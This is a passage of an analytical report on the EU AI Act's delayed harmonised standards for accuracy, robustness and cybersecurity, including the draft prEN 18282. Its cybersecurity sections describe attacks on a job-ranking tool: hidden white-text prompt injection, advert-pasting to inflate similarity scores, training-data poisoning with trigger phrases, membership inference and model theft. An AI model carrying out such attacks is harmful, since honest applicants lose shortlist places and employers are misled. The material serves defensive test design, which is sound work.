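CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission first asked them for standards in 2023 (request M/593), before the Act was final, and replaced that request with an amended one in 2025 (M/613). Under these requests, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on progress and on how smaller firms and civil society have been able to take part.

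*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists ten subjects that the requested standards must cover, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The accuracy standard should help providers choose suitable metrics and thresholds, measure accuracy reliably and document the evidence. The robustness standard should specify the conditions under which providers test. JRC accepts that a standard may not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants a general layer of requirements that make the provider's own choices "demonstrably appropriate".

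M/593 set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In October 2025, they adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The shortcut saves time, but faults reported during the enquiry may remain in the first edition, which providers will need when their duties begin.

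Accuracy and robustness were meant to be Part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework standard, prEN 18229. Outsiders can't easily tell what happened to that plan. The Part 2 entry from DIN, the German standards institute, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency. The Luxembourg data sheet lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both a new Part 4 on accuracy and a Part 5 on robustness.

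The committee most likely assigned Part 2 to transparency and moved accuracy and robustness into separate parts, which would mean that DIN's title is out of date. DIN dates the draft of Part 2 to January 2027, so an enquiry on it is unlikely to have a result before then, and the result would probably concern transparency anyway. DIN lists no draft for Parts 4 and 5. The change has also left a wrong reference in prEN 18281, which still cites Part 2 for robustness.

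Little is known about the content of the new parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for providers in any sector. It doesn't specify whether the requirements will set results a system must achieve or only steps a provider must follow.

### The first standard to be finished

Work on the quality management standard has gone much better. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, which specifies how a provider should set up and maintain a quality management system. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

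*Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the quality management standard is the first harmonised standard for the Act. Providers who follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, but the presumption doesn't extend to Article 15. A company could have excellent procedures for testing its skin-cancer detector and correcting faults, and still have to show by other means that a recall of 90% is appropriate.

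EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to citation, judging by CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 update, which expected the enquiry to start within weeks. At that speed, the committee would have to send a complete accuracy standard to enquiry around the end of 2026, only about four months after the project began, for the Commission to cite it by December 2027. That may be feasible if the committee can reuse text from its earlier work on Part 2, but it would leave little time to resolve disagreements.

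### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU law already regulates. The JRC said it was crucial that the standards appear well before August 2026, to give providers time to prepare.

The Commission proposed postponing the duties on 19 November 2025, in part because the standards were late. The proposal also belonged to a package that the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes as an effort to reduce administrative and compliance burdens on business. Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage »* reports that the amendment is now in force. The duties will begin in December 2027 and August 2028, which gives providers 16 and 12 more months respectively.

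In the same interview, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the Commission never really showed that the problems come from the legislation rather than weak enforcement. Her criticism covers the whole package, including data protection. It seems less convincing for Article 15, because stricter enforcement would not have produced the missing test methods. But the postponement doesn't produce them either, and if Parts 4 and 5 are late again, providers will face the same problem in December 2027.

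### How much the science explains

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286, its standard on quality management, under the same requests as the standards on accuracy and robustness. It has finished EN 18286 but has only just restarted its work on accuracy. Delays across the whole committee could explain why it missed the deadline of April 2025, but they can't easily explain this difference, so part of it must come from the subjects. JRC pointed out in 2024 that existing quality-management standards for other products were a useful reference, so the committee had something to build on for EN 18286.

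For robustness, the science is a large part of the problem. Two of the five approaches in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 are suitable only for comparing models, because nobody knows what value would count as robust. Others rest on doubtful assumptions. The draft suggests measuring a network's uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to answer i. It treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness. Suppose a network gives one answer 55% and the other 45%, for an entropy of 0.99 bits. If the developer multiplies the network's internal scores by 1,000, the trick that can disable some gradient-based attacks, the entropy falls to nearly zero, but the network is no harder to mislead.

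The draft also treats steady results in cross-validation as a sign that a model generalises well, although it calls the method a rough estimate. In cross-validation, a developer repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test data, so steady results are weak evidence of how the model will do on another dataset. The network for drug-resistant tuberculosis, for example, did much worse on unseen data.

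Immature science can't be the main reason why the accuracy standard is late. Recall and specificity are simple ratios, and statisticians have known how to calculate confidence intervals for them for about a century, so a committee could have written sound rules for testing a skin-cancer detector years ago. The science is less settled for systems that produce text or images, which JRC says existing international standards did not cover in 2024.

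### How much the context explains

The JRC prescribes no metrics or thresholds, mainly because these depend on the system's intended use and risks. The melanoma detector, video filter and shoplifting detector cases support this.

prEN 18281 partly solves the problem by setting rules for tasks instead of uses. The same rules for matching bounding boxes apply to detecting stop signs and detecting damaged parcels. But a task doesn't determine which errors matter. The video filter and the shoplifting detector both sort video into two classes, but one needs high recall and the other needs high precision. A standard organised by task can therefore specify how to calculate a metric, but someone still has to decide which metric matters most and what value is enough.

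Context is a good explanation for why a standard covering all systems would lack numbers, but a poor one for why the standard itself is missing. Requiring providers to report a confidence interval, or to fix the threshold before the final test, makes sense for almost any classifier. The JRC asked for general requirements of this kind in 2024.

### Who decides how many errors are acceptable

Setting an acceptance threshold also means deciding how much harm is acceptable. Among 1,000 people with melanoma, Skin Analytics's target of 95% recall allows up to 50 missed cases, while a target of 98% would allow up to 20. The stricter target would usually mean more false alarms. Engineers can estimate how many, but their expertise doesn't give them special authority to decide whether catching 30 more melanomas is worth the extra false alarms.

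A standards committee might reasonably let providers set their own thresholds, as the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 does. The draft's list of considerations for setting them includes the task, the context and good practice, but doesn't explicitly mention how much harm a failure would do or to whom.

Leaving the decision to providers isn't neutral, because a provider usually gains from a lower threshold. Its system passes sooner and at less cost, while patients bear much of the harm from missed cases. If a committee of experts lacks the authority to set the threshold, it is hard to see why the company selling the system should have more authority.

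It is uncertain whether this difficulty delayed the committee. JRC reports that members struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, which is different from disagreeing about how much harm is acceptable. Skin Analytics could choose a target, so the problem is manageable for one product with one purpose. It becomes much harder when the same standard also has to cover credit scoring and exam marking.

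### General standards and slow committees

JRC's preference for a few standards that apply to all high-risk systems makes numerical thresholds unlikely. Its brief isn't an official Commission position, but the scope of Part 4 fits this preference. JRC also wants the requirements to be clear, explicit and verifiable, and not too abstract or open. Both wishes are reasonable but hard to satisfy together. A single requirement can hardly set a precise threshold for both a skin-cancer detector and a credit-scoring program, though it can specify precisely how to document one.

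The preference affects what a standard contains more than when it appears. Standards are late because agreement among many parties takes time. JRC counted 37 standardisation activities in support of the Act in 2024 and described the process as slower than the participants had expected. As of July 2026, the committee had published 18 documents and was working on another 35, according to the Luxembourg data sheet.

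The deadline was also very ambitious. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission now wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. M/593 allowed about two years, a third of the current average, for a new field and a law that was still changing. EN 18286 missed the deadline, but it was published a little over three years after the request, which is faster than average. The delay was therefore due to the Commission's planning as well as the committee's pace.

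The order in which the standards appear may be partly due to reorganisation, but not to slowness. When the committee moved accuracy and robustness out of Part 2, it had to start two new projects more than three years after the original request. None of the published documents gives a reason for the move. Perhaps the combined text wasn't ready and the committee didn't want it to delay the work on transparency, but that is a guess.

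### Who takes part, and who can see it

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the committee. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025). The group wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

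When the group asked for such documents earlier, the Commission said that it didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. But seven Commission officials are registered as non-voting observers of the work, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the finished standards, but not for their technical content.

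The legal argument for more openness is fairly strong. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards, but it has not ruled on access to minutes or lists of participants. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acknowledged efforts to make the process inclusive but considered transparency unresolved. On 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission to improve it. This supports the complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't establish that large companies have weakened or delayed the standards.

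Some evidence suggests that outsiders have some influence. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a statement that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The committee also has a task group on inclusiveness, and every draft must still go through an enquiry in which national members and other interested parties can comment. But taking part doesn't guarantee much influence. A large company can pay several people to attend meetings for years, which most charities can't afford. The small group finishing the delayed drafts consists of experts who were already active, so it probably favours those who could afford to take part earlier.

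Unbalanced participation could plausibly lead to vaguer standards, because companies that will have to pass a test have reason to resist strict thresholds. It is a less plausible cause of delay, since including more groups usually slows agreement. Both ideas are difficult to check because, according to ETUC's newsletter, all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. If somebody proposed a minimum recall for medical systems and others rejected it, the public would have no record of who objected or why.

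### The case for a standard without numbers

Many engineers would not see the absence of numbers as a gap, because standards often specify how to reach and document a decision but leave the decision itself to the people who know the product, as EN 18286 does. Numbers can also do harm. A minimum recall of 90% for all medical detectors might be far too low for one that replaces a doctor and needlessly high for one that only sets the order in which a doctor looks at images. Providers might also stop improving a system once it reached 90%.

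Procedural rules can prevent mistakes too. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires that when a tester compares results on two separate datasets, the main difference between the datasets must be the one under study. The test of the tuberculosis network on American X-rays would have broken this rule. The requirement to fix a threshold before the assessment would stop a provider from choosing one that its system passes in the final test.

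This is a good defence of procedural standards in general, but harmonised standards have a legal effect that most other standards lack. Suppose two companies sell tuberculosis detectors that each lose 12 points of recall at new hospitals. The first company set a limit of 10 points in advance, the second set a limit of 15, and both documented their reasons. The first detector fails only because its company set a stricter limit, and the second passes. If a harmonised standard contained only this procedure, the second detector could be presumed appropriately robust, and an authority that disagreed would have to prove otherwise.

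A standard without numbers can still protect patients if an assessor can reject a limit of 15 points because it would leave too many of them undiagnosed. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires the provider to justify its limit but contains no criteria for deciding when a justification is inadequate.

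## The European draft standard for testing AI cybersecurity

The committee sent prEN 18282, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, to its members for enquiry in May 2026. According to the scope published by iTeh Standards, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal. An assessor could use such criteria to reject a provider's justification.

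The public can only partly check that promise, because the free sample contains the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, but only the headings of the clauses that set the requirements (5 to 12). DIN sells the full English text from €149.80.

The enquiry closed in mid-July 2026 in Germany and Lithuania, and no result appears to be public. iTeh Standards gives January 2027 as the planned publication date, but it also shows that the draft went to enquiry more than eight months late, so publication could be late too. The Lithuanian standards body lists a formal vote as a later stage, though CEN and CENELEC have agreed to skip that vote for some delayed drafts.

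### From circumstances to documentation

A tool that ranks job applications is a good example for working through the clauses, because recruitment tools are high-risk under the EU AI Act. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied such a tool together with a bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The tool extracts information from applications and job descriptions, turns both into lists of numbers (vectors), scores how well they match and produces a shortlist for a recruiter to choose from. Several of these stages use another company's language model without further training.

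The headings of the draft suggest this order of work:

| Clause | Step | Example for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Determine the circumstances and assets | Strangers can upload files; the ranking and the stored applications need protection |
| 7 | Identify vulnerabilities | The model may obey text inside an application |
| 8 | Identify threats | An applicant hides an instruction in white letters |
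| 9 | Determine the risks | How often this works, and who loses a place on the shortlist |
| 10 | Select and implement measures | Remove invisible text before scoring |
| 11 | Verify and test | Attack the tool with that filter switched on |
| 12 | Document | Record each step and inform the employer |

CEN-CENELEC (2026) defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and the probability of the incident. Clause 10 has headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each kind of attack. For hidden text, the filter prevents the attack. The tool could also detect it by scoring each file with and without its invisible text, and respond by passing suspicious files to a recruiter.

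The draft, prEN 18282, covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. For example, an applicant's file could contain a hidden instruction for the model, or code that exploits a bug in the software that opens the file. The draft covers only the hidden instruction, so a provider who tests only for what it covers could pass and still sell an insecure tool.

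### The five kinds of weakness

The draft's five kinds of weakness come from Article 15(5). Their definitions are public, but the sample includes no metrics, so the last column below gives a plausible measure for each.

| Weakness | Definition in the draft, shortened | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates training data, or data the system retrieves in use | Change in the outputs after the tester adds a known share of false records |
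| Model poisoning | An attacker manipulates the model's parameters, its training process or a pre-trained component | Share of deliberately planted backdoors that the provider's checks find |
| Adversarial examples | Inputs with a small change that causes very different, unwanted behaviour | Share of altered inputs on which the system errs |
| Confidentiality attacks | An attacker extracts or infers training data, parameters or hidden instructions | Amount of secret information recovered within a set number of queries |
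| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model's design, configuration or implementation | Share of attempts in which the tester exploits a flaw to a stated effect |

Some of these definitions change what a provider has to test. For data poisoning, Article 15(5) mentions only the training dataset, while the draft adds data that a system looks up during use. If the ranking tool compared new applicants with a library of past ones, false entries in that library would count as data poisoning under the draft.

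The draft's definition of adversarial examples covers only small changes to an input, so it would exclude white tape over half a stop sign. The tape would instead count as model evasion, the draft's separate term for any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs.

Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart in research for the term "model flaws". The draft standard now defines it, but the definition is very broad and slightly inconsistent. It describes a weakness "that is exploited", while a note to it says that model flaws exist independently of attacks. Testers need the second reading, because tests are meant to find flaws before anyone exploits them.

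The draft also defines prompt injection. An instruction hidden in an application is indirect prompt injection, because it reaches the model inside a document. Clause 10 has one heading for threats to generative AI, but clause 11 has no heading for prompt injection, so a provider would probably test for it under adversarial attacks.

### How to test for poisoning

Suppose a provider trains its own scoring model on 10,000 past applications. The tester adds 50 invented ones, in which weak candidates used an unusual phrase and got the job, and retrains the model. The tester then measures how many of 200 new weak applications reach the shortlist with the phrase and how many reach it without.

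| | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 11% |
| Model trained on the false records | 10% | 70% |

The effect of the poisoning is the rise that the phrase causes in the second model minus the rise it causes in the original model, which is (70 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 59 percentage points. The original model's rise is subtracted because the phrase might have a small effect even without poisoning. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the poisoning because the two models behave alike without the phrase.

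A full test would repeat this with 5, 50 and 500 false records to find how many an attacker needs. It would also train each version several times, since two training runs on the same data can give somewhat different models. For a large model, this repeated training can cost more than all the other security tests combined.

Such a test measures how easily someone could poison the model. It doesn't show whether someone already has, because the tester chose the trigger phrase and knows what to look for. If a real attacker's trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possible triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about four years. The tester can instead plant known backdoors in copies of the model and count how many the provider's checks find, though a real attacker may use a kind the checks miss.

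There is a more practical obstacle to testing the tool that Punzi and colleagues describe. Its provider didn't train the language model and can't retrain it, so only the model's developer can run the full test. The provider is still responsible for the finished tool, so it depends on the developer for information.

### How to test confidentiality

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on job applications, a successful attack could reveal to someone's current employer that they had applied for a job elsewhere.

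The choice of metric also matters here. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 1,000 people whose applications were in the training data and 1,000 whose applications were not.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly identified | 510 | 20 |
| Non-members wrongly identified | 490 | 0 |
| Share of all guesses that are correct | 51% | 51% |

Both attacks are right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, but only attack A is nearly useless. Almost half of the people it identifies never applied, whereas everyone attack B identifies did, so 20 people have lost their privacy. A sensible method would therefore report the share of members that an attack identifies while wrongly identifying almost no non-members.

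Model theft is another confidentiality attack in the draft. The attacker sends many inputs to a model, collects the outputs and trains a copy on them. The tester can measure how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs after a given number of queries. But if the original rejects 90% of applicants, a copy that rejects everyone agrees with it 90% of the time. The tester should therefore report agreement separately for the applicants the original accepts and those it rejects.

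Attackers may also want the instructions the provider wrote for the language model. These can reveal how the tool weighs qualifications, which would help an applicant manipulate it.

### What clause 11 appears to require

The headings of clause 11 cover most of what a security test needs. They start with general requirements and the life-cycle events that trigger testing. Next are tests for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, and the exploitation of models or algorithms, followed by composite and red-team tests. The last heading is for acceptance criteria.

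The page numbers in the contents list show that clause 10, on measures, takes up about twelve pages, while clause 11 runs from page 36 to page 39. Four of clause 11's headings, including the one for poisoning, are on page 37. Its subclauses on exploitation, red-team tests and acceptance criteria all start on page 39, as does clause 12. The acceptance criteria therefore fill less than a page. That is enough for a rule on how a provider should set its criteria, but hardly enough for numerical limits on five kinds of weakness in every high-risk use.

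The draft doesn't take a test method from another document either, because it has no normative references (outside documents that users of a standard must also follow). So any binding test procedure has to be in those few pages.

The sample doesn't state which events trigger a new test. For the ranking tool, one obvious trigger is a new version of the language model, which its developer might release without consulting the provider. Another is a newly published attack, which a rule covering only changes to the system would miss.

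One heading refers to the "identification" of relevant adversarial attacks, which suggests that the provider selects them. This is reasonable, because a fixed list would soon be out of date and some attacks, such as changing pixels, don't apply to a tool that reads text. But a provider could select attacks it knows its tool can withstand. Many defences for image classifiers had already looked robust because their own designers used weak tests.

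Another heading covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. An ordinary applicant may know only the product's name, while a former employee of the provider may know its instructions word for word. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without this assumption, because the attacker's knowledge affects the result, as it did for the language-model defence that relied on a hidden check. The heading appears only under adversarial testing, which is odd because knowledge matters just as much to someone who wants to poison the training data or steal the model. The general requirements may cover those cases, though.

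No heading mentions the number of attempts or statistical uncertainty. The subclause on test design may deal with both. If it doesn't, a provider could report the success rate for a single attempt even though real applicants can try repeatedly.

A red team is a group of people who play the attacker, and a composite test presumably combines several weaknesses. For example, a red team might extract the tool's instructions and then write a hidden text that exploits them. Separate tests of confidentiality and adversarial attacks would not reveal this combined attack. The result depends on who is on the team, and two red teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. The method would therefore have to specify at least their skills, time and access, and require them to report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

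### When a technique is "not reasonably attainable"

The introduction to prEN 18282 sets out four principles for applying the standard. Principle 3 recognises that security techniques are not equally mature for every type of AI system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use alternative measures if it can justify them in the technical documentation.

Such a principle makes sense because the ranking tool's provider can't run a full poisoning test on somebody else's language model. A rigid requirement would either keep the tool off the market or lead to a meaningless test that satisfies the wording. The provider could instead obtain the developer's own poisoning results, verify that nobody has altered the model since its release, and compare the rankings before and after every update. These checks are not as good as the full test, but they are better than nothing.

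The draft doesn't appear to define what is "reasonably" attainable. A provider could therefore argue that a technique is unattainable because nobody has invented it, because a supplier withholds access, or because it costs more than the provider wants to pay. The cost argument is the most worrying, since nearly every thorough security test is expensive.

Principle 3 also requires only a justification, not an equivalent level of protection. By contrast, the Act requires a provider's alternative to the Commission's common specifications to be at least equivalent to them.

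It isn't clear whether the principle applies to tests. The draft defines a "measure" as an action that addresses a risk or ensures compliance, so a test could count as one. A provider might then replace an adversarial test with a written argument. But the drafting rules for standards don't allow requirements in an introduction, so the binding clauses may be narrower. The committee could remove most of the doubt by limiting the exception to defences. A provider who can't install a particular protection can usually still measure how often attacks succeed without it.

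### A test plan for the ranking tool

The most likely attacker is an applicant who wants an undeserved place on the shortlist. Besides hiding instructions, this person could paste the job advertisement into the application. Suppose the tool represents each text as a vector of length 1 and scores an application by the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the advertisement. If an application has a similarity of s, and the tool averages the vectors of the two pasted texts, the similarity rises to

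√((1 + s) / 2)

The application's similarity would rise from 0.4 to about 0.84, putting it ahead of an honest one with 0.75. Real tools are usually more complicated, but any tool that rewards similarity may have this flaw.

The tester also has to decide which changes to an application are legitimate and which count as an attack. Careers advisers recommend adapting an application to the advertisement, for example, and nobody would call that an attack. A workable rule is that the tester may change the text as much as an attacker would, but not the applicant's actual qualifications. Any rise in rank is then undeserved, because the applicant is no better qualified than before.

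Assume that the tool also writes feedback to rejected applicants. An attacker could then try to make it include other people's details. A short plan for the two threats might look like this:

| Entry | Manipulated shortlist | Leaked applications | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | The ranking | Stored applications | Provider, with the asset list in Annex D |
| Threat model | An applicant who knows the product but not its instructions | The same, and the applicant receives a feedback letter | Provider |
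| Attacks | Hidden instructions, pasted advertisements, automated rewriting | Hidden instructions that ask for other applicants' details | Provider |
| Attempts | 300 weak applications, 20 revisions each | 300 applications, 20 revisions each | Provider |
| Pass criterion | No altered application reaches the shortlist | No letter contains details from 100 invented applications stored for the test | Provider |
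| Re-test trigger | New model version, changed instructions or newly published attack | The same, and any change in what the letters draw on | Provider |

"Provider" marks every entry for which the public part of the draft sets no value. Assets are the only partial exception, because Annex D, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, contains a list of them. The full text of clause 11 may narrow some of the other choices but is unlikely to settle them, given its length.

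If none of the 300 applications succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that an attacker of this kind succeeds with fewer than 1% of such applications. If one succeeds, the same claim would require 473 applications in total, and the provider should set that number before testing instead of adding applications after an attack succeeds. The tester also has to run each unaltered application first and use only those that the tool rejects. Otherwise the tool's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks, as they did in the stop-sign experiment.

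Even a limit of 1% can harm many people when a tool is widely used. If 100 applicants a year attack the tool at each of 500 employers and 1% succeed, about 500 honest applicants a year lose a place. That number depends on the limit the provider chooses, and those applicants have no say in the choice.

The plan measures an attack's success by who makes the shortlist rather than who gets the job. The recruiter can still stop the attacker from benefiting by rejecting a weak candidate, but may never see the honest applicant who fell off the shortlist, so the harm to that applicant can remain.

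The plan leaves out poisoning, for which this provider needs evidence from the language model's developer. It also leaves out attackers inside the provider's company, but a fuller version should include them.

### The ETSI, ISO/IEC and NIST documents

The European telecommunications standards body ETSI has already finished a standard, EN 304 223, that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems (*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025). Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. The standard covers only systems based on deep neural networks, including generative AI, so it would not apply to a ranking tool built on simple decision trees, but prEN 18282 would.

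EN 304 223 mainly sets out what organisations should do. A draft containing all 13 principles was only 16 pages long, which leaves little room for test methods. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to a British code of practice and to guidelines from British and American security agencies, and reports that a separate specification for assessing conformity was still in development. EN 304 223 also gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, since the first standard to gain that status was EN 18286, which came later.

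ETSI's technical report TR 104 066 is closer to a handbook for testers. Besides adversarial attacks, it covers metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, reversing the order of an applicant's two degrees should not change the applicant's rank. It also covers differential testing, which compares several systems on the same inputs, and techniques that require full knowledge of the model. The report can help a provider choose a method but doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

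ISO/IEC 27090 is an international document on security threats to AI systems. prEN 18282 adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft. It cites ISO/IEC 27090 as a draft, so that document was apparently still unpublished in May 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which makes it a good checklist for a threat model. A provider using it for the test plan would consider attackers who only want to disrupt the tool, for example by making it reject everyone. But it contains no pass criterion, and following it is voluntary.

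The documents complement each other reasonably well. NIST's taxonomy helps a provider list the attacks, ETSI's report describes ways to test some of them, and EN 304 223 sets out basic precautions. A provider or an authority still has to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable.

It is also uncertain how well such documents will keep up with attackers. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, criticised the Act for giving too little detail on cybersecurity, for confining ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to an advisory role and for setting no timetable for updates. Her claim that Article 15 deals only with training goes too far, because the adversarial examples and many of the confidentiality attacks it covers happen in use. Her concern about updates is stronger. When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote on a standard, they plan to start on the next version immediately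 after publication, but committees need years to revise a standard, while attackers can revise a text in minutes.

### Grading the effort an attacker needs

Security evaluators have long accepted that no product withstands every attack. Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards, grades products by how much effort an attack requires. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is the current edition of the Common Criteria evaluation methodology. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) lists factors that evaluators score, including the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product and access to it.

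An invented scale for the ranking tool shows how this might work. More points mean more effort.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a hidden instruction from a web forum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimising a text with software for a week | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Writing a text with the help of stolen instructions | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |

If the required level is 10, the tool has to withstand the first two attacks but may fail against the third. An employer learns much more from this than from being told that the tool is "resilient". The provider would also have to state the attacker's knowledge and time, which are often missing from ordinary attack success rates. Grading also fits Principle 4 of the European draft, which recognises that no one can eliminate every cybersecurity risk.

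The scheme would need some changes for AI systems. An attack on a smartcard typically either extracts the secret key or fails, whereas a text from a web forum might deceive the ranking tool once in 200 attempts. A grade would therefore have to specify a maximum success rate for attacks as well as a level of effort.

An attack on an AI system can also be very easy to repeat. Somebody may need a week to find a text that works against the ranking tool, but thousands of applicants can then copy it in seconds. Smartcard evaluators handle a similar problem by scoring the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Once the text is public, the score for repeating the attack matters more, and it would often be close to zero.

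The effort needed to attack a system can also fall quickly. Some attacks on image classifiers took a specialist to set up until Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which let people with little expertise run them. An AI system's grade would therefore need a date and probably an expiry date.

Athalye and colleagues would object more fundamentally, since they reject limits on an attacker's computing effort. Their argument is convincing for claims about a model, but a grade is a claim about how hard an attack is, which depends on the whole system. If the employer accepts only one application per verified identity, an attacker who wants 20 attempts at the real tool needs 20 identities. This makes the attack much harder without any change to the language model, provided that the attacker can't practise on a copy of the tool elsewhere.

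Common Criteria (2022) also has a framework for specifying evaluation methods, which could suit AI better than a single scale. Specialists in recruitment software could write a method for evaluating tools that rank applicants, specifying the attacks, the number of identities and the permitted success rate. Attacks on stop signs would have to be scored differently, because the attacker needs only a roll of tape and no identity.

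## What a standard validation method would have to specify

Accuracy and robustness need written evaluation methods as much as cybersecurity does. Until the harmonised standards arrive, a provider can use two guides from Spain's AI supervisory agency, a plan for layered standards by Tamponi and colleagues, and work by NIST, the US standards institute. These help a provider design a test, but none defines what result is good enough.

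### Advice for providers in Spain

The Spanish agency developed its non-binding guides in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out the Act's requirements under an authority's supervision. On accuracy, AESIA (2025) tells providers to choose metrics that fit the system's intended purpose and the risks they have identified, and to record their reasons. Test data should represent the intended use and share no examples with the training data. Providers should also compare the system with simple alternatives, such as a program that always gives the most common answer, and use statistical tests to check whether differences between models could be due to chance.

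This is sensible advice, but such tests can only show that a new melanoma detector is better than an old one, and both might still miss too many melanomas. The guide sets no minimum performance and no sample size.

One of its worked examples also shows that a provider can document its reason for choosing a metric and still choose an unsuitable one. An imaginary provider develops software that sorts complaints into true and false ones. The main risk is that the software labels a true complaint as false, so nobody deals with it properly. The provider chooses AUROC, which doesn't show what share of true complaints the software rejects at the threshold in use. Readers could calculate that share from the counts of true and false positives and negatives, which the provider publishes, but it should have been the main metric.

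The same provider collects equal numbers of complaints from each region. Suppose the software recognises 95% of true complaints in a region that produces 80% of them, and 75% in the region that produces the rest. The average over equal samples is 85%, but in use the software would recognise 91%. Equal samples are useful for measuring small regions, as long as the provider reweights the results before quoting a national figure.

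To keep training and test data apart, the provider computes a hash of each complaint, a code derived from its text. Comparing hashes catches only exact copies. If somebody files a complaint twice and changes a comma, the two hashes differ, and one version can end up in each set.

AESIA's other example is a system that ranks employees for promotion. The provider measures it by discounted cumulative gain,

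DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where relᵢ is the relevance of the employee in place i, so good candidates count for more near the top. But somebody has to decide how relevant each employee is. If the provider uses past promotions for this, a system that reproduces the managers' favouritism gets a perfect score.

AESIA (2025) describes six steps for assessing robustness. The provider sets objectives and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider can add objectives, rethink the experiments or correct the analysis. The provider then repeats the process until the system reaches the goal. In the worked example, the provider's own design team sets the thresholds.

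This kind of repetition is normal during development, but it would be nearly worthless as a final test because the provider could keep changing the experiment until the system passed.

The complaint software again shows how precisely a method must define a perturbation. The provider makes random changes to 5% of the words in each complaint and studies how the output changes. In a 200-word complaint, that is ten words, and one of them could be "not". The right answer may then have changed too, so a different output wouldn't necessarily be an error.

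### Frameworks for building a test

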